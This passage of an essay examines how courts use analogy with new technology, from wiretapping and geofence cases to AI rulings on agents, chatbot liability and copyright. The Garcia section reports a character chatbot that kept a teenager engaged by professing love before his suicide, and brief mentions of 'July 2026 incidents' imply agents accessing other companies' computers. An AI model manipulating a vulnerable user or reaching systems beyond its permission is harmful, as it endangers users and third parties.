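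The Court abandoned this approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967), 39 years after *Olmstead*. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth where Charles Katz was placing bets. The majority held that the amendment "protects people, not places", so it did not matter that the device never entered the booth. Later courts adopted Justice John Marshall Harlan's test of whether a person has an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Congress had restricted wiretapping in 1934, and in 1968 it enacted a detailed wiretap warrant procedure that the Court could not have written itself.

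Harlan's test became harder to apply when companies began to hold people's records. In the 1970s the Court decided that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily given that information to a company. Applied literally, this third-party doctrine would also have let police obtain a record of almost everywhere a person had been, since phone companies log which cell towers each phone connects to.

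In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused, by five votes to four, to extend the doctrine that far. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for a suspect in a series of robberies. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that a company held the records, as in the earlier cases. But he found that they revealed far more about a person's life than a list of telephone numbers, and that people did not really choose to share them, because a phone produces them just by being switched on. He left the bank and telephone decisions standing. This is distinguishing in the strict sense that the Stanford entry describes, in which a court adds a condition to an old rule without changing the results of the earlier cases.

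The U.S. Supreme Court took the reasoning a step further in *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026). Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to hand over data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the new question was whether *Carpenter*, a case about days or months of phone-company records, also covered a few hours of data from a company like Google.

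Justice Elena Kagan checked each of the reasons for *Carpenter* against Google's Location History service. *Carpenter* had relied on how much cell-tower records revealed, and Google's data revealed more. It placed a phone within about 20 metres, and sometimes on a particular floor, while tower records gave only an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Google logged a position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. Police could trace a person's past movements with either kind of record. Users were also more likely to regard Google's records as their own, since many treated the service as a travel diary.

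The government's best argument for treating Location History differently from cell tower records was that users had to turn it on, whereas nobody can use a mobile phone without generating tower records. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, sometimes warning that their devices would not work correctly otherwise, and that the prompt did not tell them how often or how precisely Google would track them. She also thought that deciding protection feature by feature would reflect a misunderstanding of how people use phones. The argument about duration failed because the amendment applies without police having to collect a minimum amount of data.

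Six justices agreed that there had been a search, but not all on the same principle. Justice Neil Gorsuch rejects the *Katz* test and reached the result through property law, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Sunstein calls such settlements "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept an outcome without sharing a theory of it. They let a deeply divided court decide cases, but they also make the next case harder to predict, because the two theories can lead to different results when the technology changes.

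### Filling gaps in civil-law systems

In much of continental Europe and Latin America, legislatures have set out the main rules of private law in comprehensive codes. Earlier decisions carry weight there, but a judge normally has to base a judgment on the code itself. The drafters knew their codes had gaps. The French Civil Code of 1804 forbids judges to refuse to decide a case because the law is silent or obscure, but it gives no method for deciding such a case.

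Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, which took effect in 1912, sets out how judges should fill gaps in the law. They first apply the code according to its wording or interpretation. If no provision applies, they turn to customary law. If there is no custom either, they must decide by the rule they would make as legislators, guided by established scholarship and case law.

The judge's power under the article is narrower than it sounds, because the judge has to frame a rule fit for all similar cases and cannot simply favour the more sympathetic party. The rule must also fit with the rest of the code. This approach is at least more candid than Cardozo's, because the judge makes the rule openly, as the article requires, whereas Cardozo had to present a new rule as an old one.

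Courts in most code systems try analogy before anything bolder. The Spanish Civil Code allows a judge to apply a provision to a case it does not mention if the two cases are similar and the same reason applies to both. German lawyers ask whether the gap is unplanned, meaning that the legislature overlooked the situation rather than omitting it on purpose, and whether the interests at stake are comparable. The judge may extend a single provision or derive a broader principle from several. The question of whether the gap is unplanned has no close counterpart in Cardozo's reasoning. It matters because a judge who fills a deliberate gap overrules the legislature.

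Criminal law is the main exception, since judges there may use analogy only in the defendant's favour. Germany has a particular reason to take this limit seriously. In 1935 the Nazi government changed the criminal code to let judges punish acts that no statute covered if the idea behind some statute and "healthy popular sentiment" called for it. The Allies abolished the provision after the war, and the German constitution of 1949 allows punishment only if the act was already punishable by law when it was committed.

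The electricity cases show that the outcome can depend on where a court draws the line between interpretation and analogy. In 1896 and again in 1899, Germany's Reichsgericht read "thing" in the definition of theft as a physical object, which excluded electricity. The Dutch statute used *goed*, a word closer to "good" or "property". In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a dentist in The Hague who had tampered with his electricity meter. It reasoned that people can produce electricity, control it and transfer it to others, and that electricity has value because producing it takes money and effort. The court concluded that the offence covered electricity because its purpose was to protect property.

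The Dutch court could say that it was interpreting a word, not using analogy. Its word was broader than the German one, but that does not fully explain the different rulings. The French criminal code also used the word "thing", and in 1912 France's highest court held that electricity was one because it passes from the supplier's possession into the customer's. The French and Dutch judges considered how theft affects its victim, while the German judges considered what a thing is made of.

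The legislature closed the gap less than a year after the second ruling, and nobody went to prison under a reading of the law that a court adopted after the fact. But the new offence stayed close to the cases that had prompted it. It punishes people who draw current through a conductor not meant for the proper use of the installation, which describes a wire clipped to a power line far better than a phone charger in an office socket. German civil courts, which the ban on analogy did not bind, applied the rules on sales to electricity supply contracts without waiting for a new statute.

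In 1996 the Dutch Supreme Court held that computer data was not a *goed* (a good), because the owner of a copied file still has it. Since the court had explained its decision, the reasoning could be extended to later cases. In 2012 it held that a virtual amulet and mask from the online game *RuneScape* were goods, because the boy whom two others had forced to hand them over no longer controlled them. A test based on physical properties would have put the file and the amulet in the same category, whereas the court's test separates them by whether the owner lost control.

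### What the lasting analogies had in common

The analogies that lasted usually relied on what the old rule did for people, and seldom on a physical fact about the old technology. Foreseeable injury, the use of one's land and control of one's property mean much the same whatever machine is involved. Entering a house seemed essential to a search only because, before the telephone, officers had hardly any other way to search. Taft's approach gave police a clear line, and critics still complain that Harlan's test gives them much less guidance. But the clarity of Taft's line depended on a limit to police technology that had already disappeared.

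Cardozo also had earlier cases about a scaffold and a coffee urn. Without them, he would have had to extend the exception from poison to cars in one step, and Buick's claim that it covered only destructive things would have been much harder to answer. *Carpenter* served the same purpose for Kagan. These intermediate cases let judges find out which features mattered while little was at stake, but they arrive only as fast as people are hurt and can afford to sue. Courts have had only a few years to accumulate such cases about general-purpose AI.

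Both Cardozo and Douglas decided less than they could have. Cardozo left open whether parts makers could be liable, and Douglas did not set the height at which a landowner's rights end. A narrow ruling leaves people uncertain for longer, but it is easier to correct if the judge has misunderstood the technology. Crootof and Ard advise courts to re-examine their analogies regularly, because one that fitted at first can become entrenched after the facts have changed. *Olmstead* supports their advice, since Taft's majority opinion remained law until 37 years after his death.

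The earlier courts also dealt with technology whose relevant features stayed the same. A car built in 1930 could still injure its passengers through a bad wheel, so *MacPherson* was as useful then as in 1916. In *Chatrie*, seven years passed between the robbery and the Supreme Court's decision. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the Court ruled, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The ruling still protects location records that other companies hold. The Court of Appeals must now decide whether the 2019 warrant, which relied on a system Google has since stopped using, was reasonable.

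## What courts have decided about AI so far

Many of the court rulings on general-purpose AI so far depend on how the court classifies the AI system. An AI system can resemble both a customer's tool and an uninvited visitor, both a defective car and a dangerous book, or both a reader and a copyist, and the law treats the two differently in each case. Most of these rulings come from trial courts or from the early stages of a case, so few other judges have to follow them.

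### Is an AI agent a tool or an actor?

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can perform tasks such as finding and buying a product on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and neither worked.

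In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California counterpart. In its complaint, Amazon compared Perplexity to a burglar and argued that trespass is still unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick", as MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reports. Perplexity replied that Amazon was really worried about advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

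Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts from different social networks, and Facebook users willingly gave it their login details. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from those users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's suit.

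On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had withdrawn its permission and the shoppers' permission was not enough. She granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

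The Power Ventures precedent fits the Perplexity case less clearly than the injunction suggested. McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, points out that Power had built a competing service, imported Facebook users' information into it and used their networks to market itself. A Comet user, by contrast, is just shopping. He also criticises Chesney for not asking whether an agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant who has borrowed someone's password. Whether the precedent covers Perplexity depends on why Power lost. It does if the reason was that a computer's owner decides who may use it, but it fits poorly if the reason was that Power was taking a rival's customers.

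The appeal judges heard both comparisons in June. Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has entered the store. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Judge Eric Tung suggested a third comparison, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Brittain's Reuters report, *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*. Judge John Hinderaker, also on the panel, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

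On 4 August the panel vacated the injunction without choosing an analogy. Judge Milan Smith wrote that cases about older technologies did not offer "a perfect analogue", and he relied mainly on the words of the statute. Amazon had to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The Supreme Court had explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The panel then looked at which machines communicated, drawing on a description from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Amazon's servers exchanged data only with the browser on the user's computer, never with Perplexity's servers.

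The panel rejected the remaining possibility, that the Assistant had entered, because the Act's word "whoever" does not cover software. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It observed that the earlier court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused mostly on whether Power had permission. Under the new ruling, a judge considers permission only after the plaintiff has shown that the defendant was the one who accessed the computers. The old result can stand because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* presents as the main factual difference between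 the two cases.

Perplexity also had a helpful precedent, though the panel did not think it fitted perfectly either. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge found no access by the maker of a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant goes beyond passive collection because it clicks and buys. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) concludes that the deciding factor was a feature the two products shared: neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

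Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit like Amazon's, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity's access had been a crime, its customers might have been guilty of helping, and the panel thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed as well. That statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access.

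The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the panel thought that a worse shopping experience was a fairly abstract injury, and that users who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant for it. An injunction would, in Smith's words, "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The reasoning is weakest where it moves from calling the agent a tool to calling it the user's tool, because more than one party can control a tool. The shopper chooses the task, but Perplexity's servers determine each click, and Amazon argued that this made the company more than a bystander. The panel answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to access. It left open whether a company with more control over its agent, or one whose servers contact the website directly, would be the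 one gaining access.

Many agents already run outside the user's machine. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer and that the industry is moving away from software on the user's machine. Under that distinction, two agents could buy the same toaster for the same customer, but only the company behind one of them would risk liability for hacking.

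Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. A company whose agent follows its user's instructions would presumably share the user's right to enter a website, but would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data. This borrows from the old rule that an employer is liable for what an employee does on the job, but not for what the employee does for personal purposes. It is a better test than the location of a server because it would still apply if the company redesigned its product. But a website's operator cannot see what the customer asked the agent to do. Wu acknowledges this and suggests that the operator examine the requests that reach its servers and get the remaining evidence through discovery in a lawsuit, which is slow and expensive for a small shop.

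The ruling may also matter for the July 2026 incidents. If an agent is always a tool, the obvious user in those incidents was the company running the test. That company could then be said to have "accessed" the other companies' computers, and intent would be the main obstacle to prosecution.

Smith tried to keep the decision from being read too broadly. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," he wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The panel did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel judged only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far.

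Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter because the August ruling relied on a description of how those servers work.

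Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store that week. Shoppers using Muse there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Contract law applies to shoppers more easily than hacking law does, because they are the ones who accepted the terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if every website set its own rules for agents. He also thinks that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that website operators need some power to refuse access to fend off attacks. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature uses agents to complete purchases on other retailers' sites, so a rule that let any website block any agent would bind Amazon too.

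### Is a chatbot a product, a service or speech?

Strict liability applies to defective products but not to services, where an injured person normally has to prove negligence. The American Law Institute's influential summary of the law defines a product as tangible property, but adds that electricity can be a product if its distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. American courts have therefore already extended the category to something intangible.

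Courts have been less willing to extend product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. The court also remarked that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. That could include a chatbot, although a chatbot's output, like the book's, is mostly words.

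*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that play fictional characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that it provided a service, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims in any case. It compared the chatbot's replies to songs and video games, whose makers had defeated similar suits over suicide and violence.

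In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had to explain how a chatbot resembled other media that the First Amendment protects, not just list them. Sunstein considers this step the hardest in any analogy. A song expresses something its writer chose to say, but nobody at Character Technologies had chosen the sentences that Setzer read. The company had a reasonable reply, that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, and Conway did allow it to raise its users' rights.

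The judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaint that the app did not check users' ages clearly concerns a defect in the app. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking by professing love for him is harder to classify. The company's training decisions made such replies likely, which seems like a matter of design, but the harm came through what the chatbot said.

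Conway also let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. That theory raises a question much like the one Cardozo left open about the maker of the Buick's wheel.

The judge ruled only that Garcia's case could go forward if her allegations were true. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the classification.

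Later suits, including Florida's against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, test the same categories on different facts. Whether a chatbot is a product may matter less when a state sues, because consumer protection laws against unfair and deceptive practices generally cover both goods and services.

Another suit concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. Unlike the chatbot user who died in Garcia's case, the victims of a shooting have no dealings with the company. Since *MacPherson*, this alone does not defeat a claim against a manufacturer. A larger obstacle is that courts often treat a deliberate crime, such as a gunman's decision to kill, as breaking the link between a company's conduct and the injury, unless the company should have foreseen the crime.

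Earlier publishing cases offer analogies for both sides. A company can cite *Winter* to argue that a chatbot which answers questions is a kind of reference book. Victims can cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader followed its instructions. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and a chatbot developer is unlikely to make a similar concession. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can also react to its user and receive signs that the user is dangerous, which makes it resemble a professional adviser more than a publisher.

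A bill in New Jersey would classify chatbots as products, so that judges would not have to decide the question by analogy to older cases. The question is far from settled there. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court applied New Jersey's product liability law to a program that estimated whether defendants would reoffend if released before trial. A man released after such an assessment had allegedly killed the plaintiff's son. The court held that the program was not a product, partly because it supplied information and recommendations. A statute could reverse that result for chatbots, but it could not settle whether their output is protected speech, because the First Amendment overrides state law. Juries would also still have to decide what makes a conversation defective.

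### Is training on protected works more like reading or copying?

Much of the text that developers use to train language models is under copyright. A person can read a book and learn from its style without infringing copyright, but a developer must first copy the book onto its computers, and copyright law generally reserves copying to the owner. In the United States the dispute is therefore about fair use, a defence that excuses some copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. They give particular weight to whether the use is transformative, which means it serves a new purpose and does not merely replace the work.

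In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on the use of books to train AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books Anthropic used to train its language model, Claude. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The plaintiffs feared a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competitors.

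Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren comparison. He said that training AI on books, unlike teaching children with them, creates a machine that lets one person produce countless competing works with almost no effort. He thought those works could badly damage the market for some kinds of books, and that training without permission would therefore be illegal in many cases. Yet he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of this damage. He stressed that they had made the wrong arguments and that his decision did not make Meta's conduct lawful in general.

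Chhabria's objection is stronger as a matter of analogy. The law leaves readers free to learn from books partly because a human reader learns slowly and writes few books. Alsup's comparison leaves out these limits, which made the learning harmless to authors. But his approach has the advantage that a judge doesn't have to predict how machine-written books will affect sales, and neither judge had good evidence on that.

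Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had obtained the books. He found that buying printed copies, scanning them and discarding the paper was fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Facing possible damages for the pirated copies, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It ended the case before an appeals court could consider the comparison with readers.

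An appeals court has ruled on a different kind of AI, a legal search engine that ROSS Intelligence built to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. ROSS trained it on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found in February 2025 that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, comparing their editors to a sculptor choosing which marble to cut away. He also rejected ROSS's fair-use defence because its tool served much the same purpose as Westlaw and competed with it.

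The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use. The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so developers of language models can argue that the decision does not apply to them. A tool that points lawyers to existing judgments is also an easy case, because it replaces the service it was trained on. A language model can also replace a headnote, but it has many other uses, and a court would have to decide which of them to weigh.

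Two European courts, one British and one German, have also considered whether a trained model contains copies of its training material. They reached opposite conclusions a week apart in November 2025. The answer can decide a case because neither country's law has a general fair-use defence.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the model's training because it could not show that any of the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy, at least for a moment. She ruled that Stable Diffusion did not meet this test because its weights, the numbers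 that training adjusts, were influenced by Getty's pictures but did not store them. Getty won only a limited trademark claim, over generated images that bore versions of its watermarks. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model and that this counted as copying under German and EU law. The lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the model's parameters, but a copy still counts if people need technical help to perceive it. German law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception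 does not cover keeping the works inside a model.

The two decisions differ partly because the evidence did. The London judge had evidence that the model did not store the training images, while the Munich court saw that the model could reproduce lyrics on request. Whether a model contains a particular work may depend on how often the work appeared in the training data and how the developer trained the model. If so, whether "models" store copies is too general a question for a court to ask. The courts also disagree on principle, because the English approach looks for something stored in the model and the German one for the ability to get the work back. The German court's functional view contrasts with the electricity cases, where it was the German judges who insisted on a physical object.

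OpenAI had also argued in Munich that its users were responsible for the lyrics because they had typed the prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the model and run it. Nine months later, Perplexity persuaded the Ninth Circuit of nearly the opposite, though under a different statute and in a case where the user had asked for a purchase and received one. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when issued, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

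## Where reasoning from precedent breaks down

MacPherson's claim against Buick was well suited to a court. The earlier cases all raised the same question, and the people alleged to have been careless worked at Buick. MacPherson knew whom to sue, and Buick could afford to pay him. If the court had been wrong about cars, later judges would have had decades to correct the mistake. Cases about general-purpose AI often lack one or more of these advantages.

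### One system with many source cases

A judge picks an earlier case to follow by the feature that justifies its rule. A system that does many things can share such features with several earlier cases that have different rules, so the outcome depends on which case the judge picks. This happened even with a fairly simple product in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), where three competing comparisons were each partly right. Aereo rented small antennas to subscribers, who used them to record broadcast television and watch it over the internet. Aereo compared its equipment to a home antenna and video recorder, which courts had held lawful. The Supreme Court's majority compared Aereo to a cable company, which would have infringed copyright. The dissent preferred "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card", where any infringement is the customer's.

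Crootof and Ard observe that whoever wins the "battle of analogies" often wins the larger dispute, which gives lawyers a reason to offer incomplete or misleading analogies. Lawyers can also influence the result by how they frame the question. For example, asking whether people who find work through an app are more like employees or independent contractors implies that one of those two bodies of law must govern them, while asking whether they fit any existing category suggests that a legislature should create a new one.

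A general-purpose model gives lawyers many more comparisons. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot resembles a reference book, whose publisher is seldom liable for mistakes in it. It also resembles a pharmacist, who owes a professional duty of care, and a defective device, whose maker may be liable even if it wasn't careless. In the appeal between Amazon and Perplexity, the judges heard several comparisons and adopted none.

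Judges can avoid much of this difficulty by classifying a system separately for each rule. Crootof and Ard suggest that a self-driving truck could be a vehicle when a court applies the speed limit and a "servant", the old legal term for an employee, when it decides whether the truck's owner must pay for a crash. The purpose of each rule then narrows the choice. This works less well for a chatbot that answers medical questions, because the reasons for treating it as a publisher and as a pharmacist both apply. Courts protect publishers so that ideas can circulate freely, and they hold pharmacists to a high standard because patients rely on them.

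### Rules written for human minds

Many rules depend on what somebody intended, knew or could have foreseen. When software chooses the harmful step, there may be nobody with the required state of mind. This is why specialists doubt that the federal hacking statute covers the July 2026 incidents.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, raise a similar problem in the law of war. They act independently, unlike ordinary weapons, and do not respond to the threat of punishment, unlike soldiers. Crootof and Ard consider child soldiers and animals used in combat the closest parallels for deciding who should answer for these weapons' mistakes, because they share both traits. But international criminal law does not hold children or animals individually liable, so even the best analogy leaves nobody accountable.

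Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that defamation law can cover statements with no human author, such as ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. Drawing on work by the law professor Eugene Volokh, he points out that liability in American law depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, which usually means at least careless, regardless of who composed the words. In 1983, for example, a Georgia appeals court dealt with a libel claim against a phone company whose directory had turned a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", into "Get it in rear". On this view, an AI developer is liable if a defective design produced the false statement, or if the developer learns of the statement and keeps publishing it.

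This answer works well where carelessness is enough for liability, because the court can examine the people who built and run the system, but it does not help where a rule requires intent. Correcting the error may also be harder than it is for a newspaper, which can delete an article from its website. A chatbot generates each answer anew and may repeat the accusation in different words.

Negligence has a related difficulty, which Dickinson acknowledges. He imagines a self-driving truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its navigation system has mistaken stopped cars for scenery. The makers could foresee crashes in general, but the error comes from the weights of a neural network, and the injured driver may be unable to identify any careless decision by an engineer.

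### Harms that lawsuits miss

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and it needs a plaintiff who can sue and a defendant who can pay. In the Washington University Law Review, the legal scholar Noam Kolt shows how both conditions can fail with AI tools that write code. If a tool produces code with a security flaw, the people who suffer most are the users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the tool. They will struggle to hold the tool's developer responsible, partly because the engineer who failed to check the code may be liable instead. Each user may lose too little to make suing worthwhile, even if their combined losses are enormous. And a flaw in widely used software could cause more damage than any single company or insurer could pay for.

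To see how much this last problem matters, suppose a developer's system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it cannot pay more than that, however large the judgment against it. Its expected liability is therefore 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, which is 5% of the expected harm. A $200 million safety measure that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer four times what it saved in liability.

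The shortfall depends on how large the harm is compared with the company. The same developer would face the full cost of a $10 billion accident and half the cost of a $100 billion one. The calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins. If the victims had an even chance of winning, the 5% would fall to 2.5%. Executives have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including their reputations and their consciences, but the threat of lawsuits would add little.

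Court procedure can deal with part of the problem. Class actions let many people with small losses sue together, and courts can sometimes forbid conduct before it does damage. A law could also require developers to carry insurance. In the example, another $50 billion of cover would raise the developer's share from 5% to 10%, though insurers might not be willing to sell that much, even as a group.

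Who sues also affects which harms courts consider. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) notes that well-resourced authors, artists and large companies brought many of the early suits over generative AI. Copyright owners have money at stake and a clear right to rely on, whereas courts tend to dismiss privacy claims unless the injury is concrete. In a suit against GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, the judge rejected the privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified any specific sensitive information. Part of Solow-Niederman's remedy is more lawsuits, brought by a wider range of people.

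She also values lawsuits because they can force companies to disclose information, although her own example shows that a company can sometimes avoid this. When OpenAI tried to move a libel case to federal court, the judge ordered it to provide details of its ownership. OpenAI withdrew its request, and the case returned to state court.

### Entrenched and dangerous analogies

Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. A submarine could not sink an enemy merchant ship until the passengers and crew were safe. A large warship can take people aboard or escort the captured vessel to port, but a submarine has too little room for the passengers and is too vulnerable to act as an escort. Navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War, but the treaties still technically bind the states that joined them. Crootof and Ard use the episode to show what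 happens when lawmakers extend an old rule without asking whether the new machine can comply with it. A judge could make the same mistake as the diplomats who negotiated these treaties.

A poor analogy can survive because people have planned around it and value the stability. It can also shape what people work on later. For example, disability advocates in the United States argued that a law on "places" of public accommodation covered websites. They made many sites more accessible, but Crootof and Ard think the focus on places may have distracted them from other parts of the internet that disabled people could not use.

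The same authors see a dangerous analogy in the debate over whether AI researchers should publish their work openly. Supporters of openness compare AI research to software security, where disclosing a flaw tends to help because developers can fix it fairly easily. If nobody can quickly fix a weakness that AI research exposes, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

In litigation, the risk is that the first case is atypical. Getty's American complaint against Stability AI includes a generated picture of two footballers whose arms have merged, with a blurred Getty watermark. Solow-Niederman worries that such a striking image could sway a judge on copyright, although its ugliness is irrelevant and the watermark mainly concerns the trademark claim. She also warned in 2024 that the ROSS case, which was about a legal search engine, might shape later rulings on chatbots. Companies might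 treat the case as permission or as a warning even if it did not apply to them.

She recommends that the first courts to consider a technology rule narrowly. The Third Circuit did roughly this when it distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Lawyers on both sides of the chatbot cases will probably still cite it because there is no closer precedent.

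### Six years from complaint to appeal

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS on 6 May 2020, and the appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), which criticises the decision. During those nearly six and a half years, OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A late ruling is also harder to enforce, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. Solow-Niederman points out that a developer cannot remove disputed data from a finished model without retraining it. A court that finds the training unlawful must either leave the model in use or impose a very expensive change on a company that could not have known the rule when it acted.

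Courts can move faster when a party asks for an urgent order. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, an appeals court ruled nine months after Amazon filed its complaint, but only on the preliminary injunction.

### The case for leaving technology to the common law

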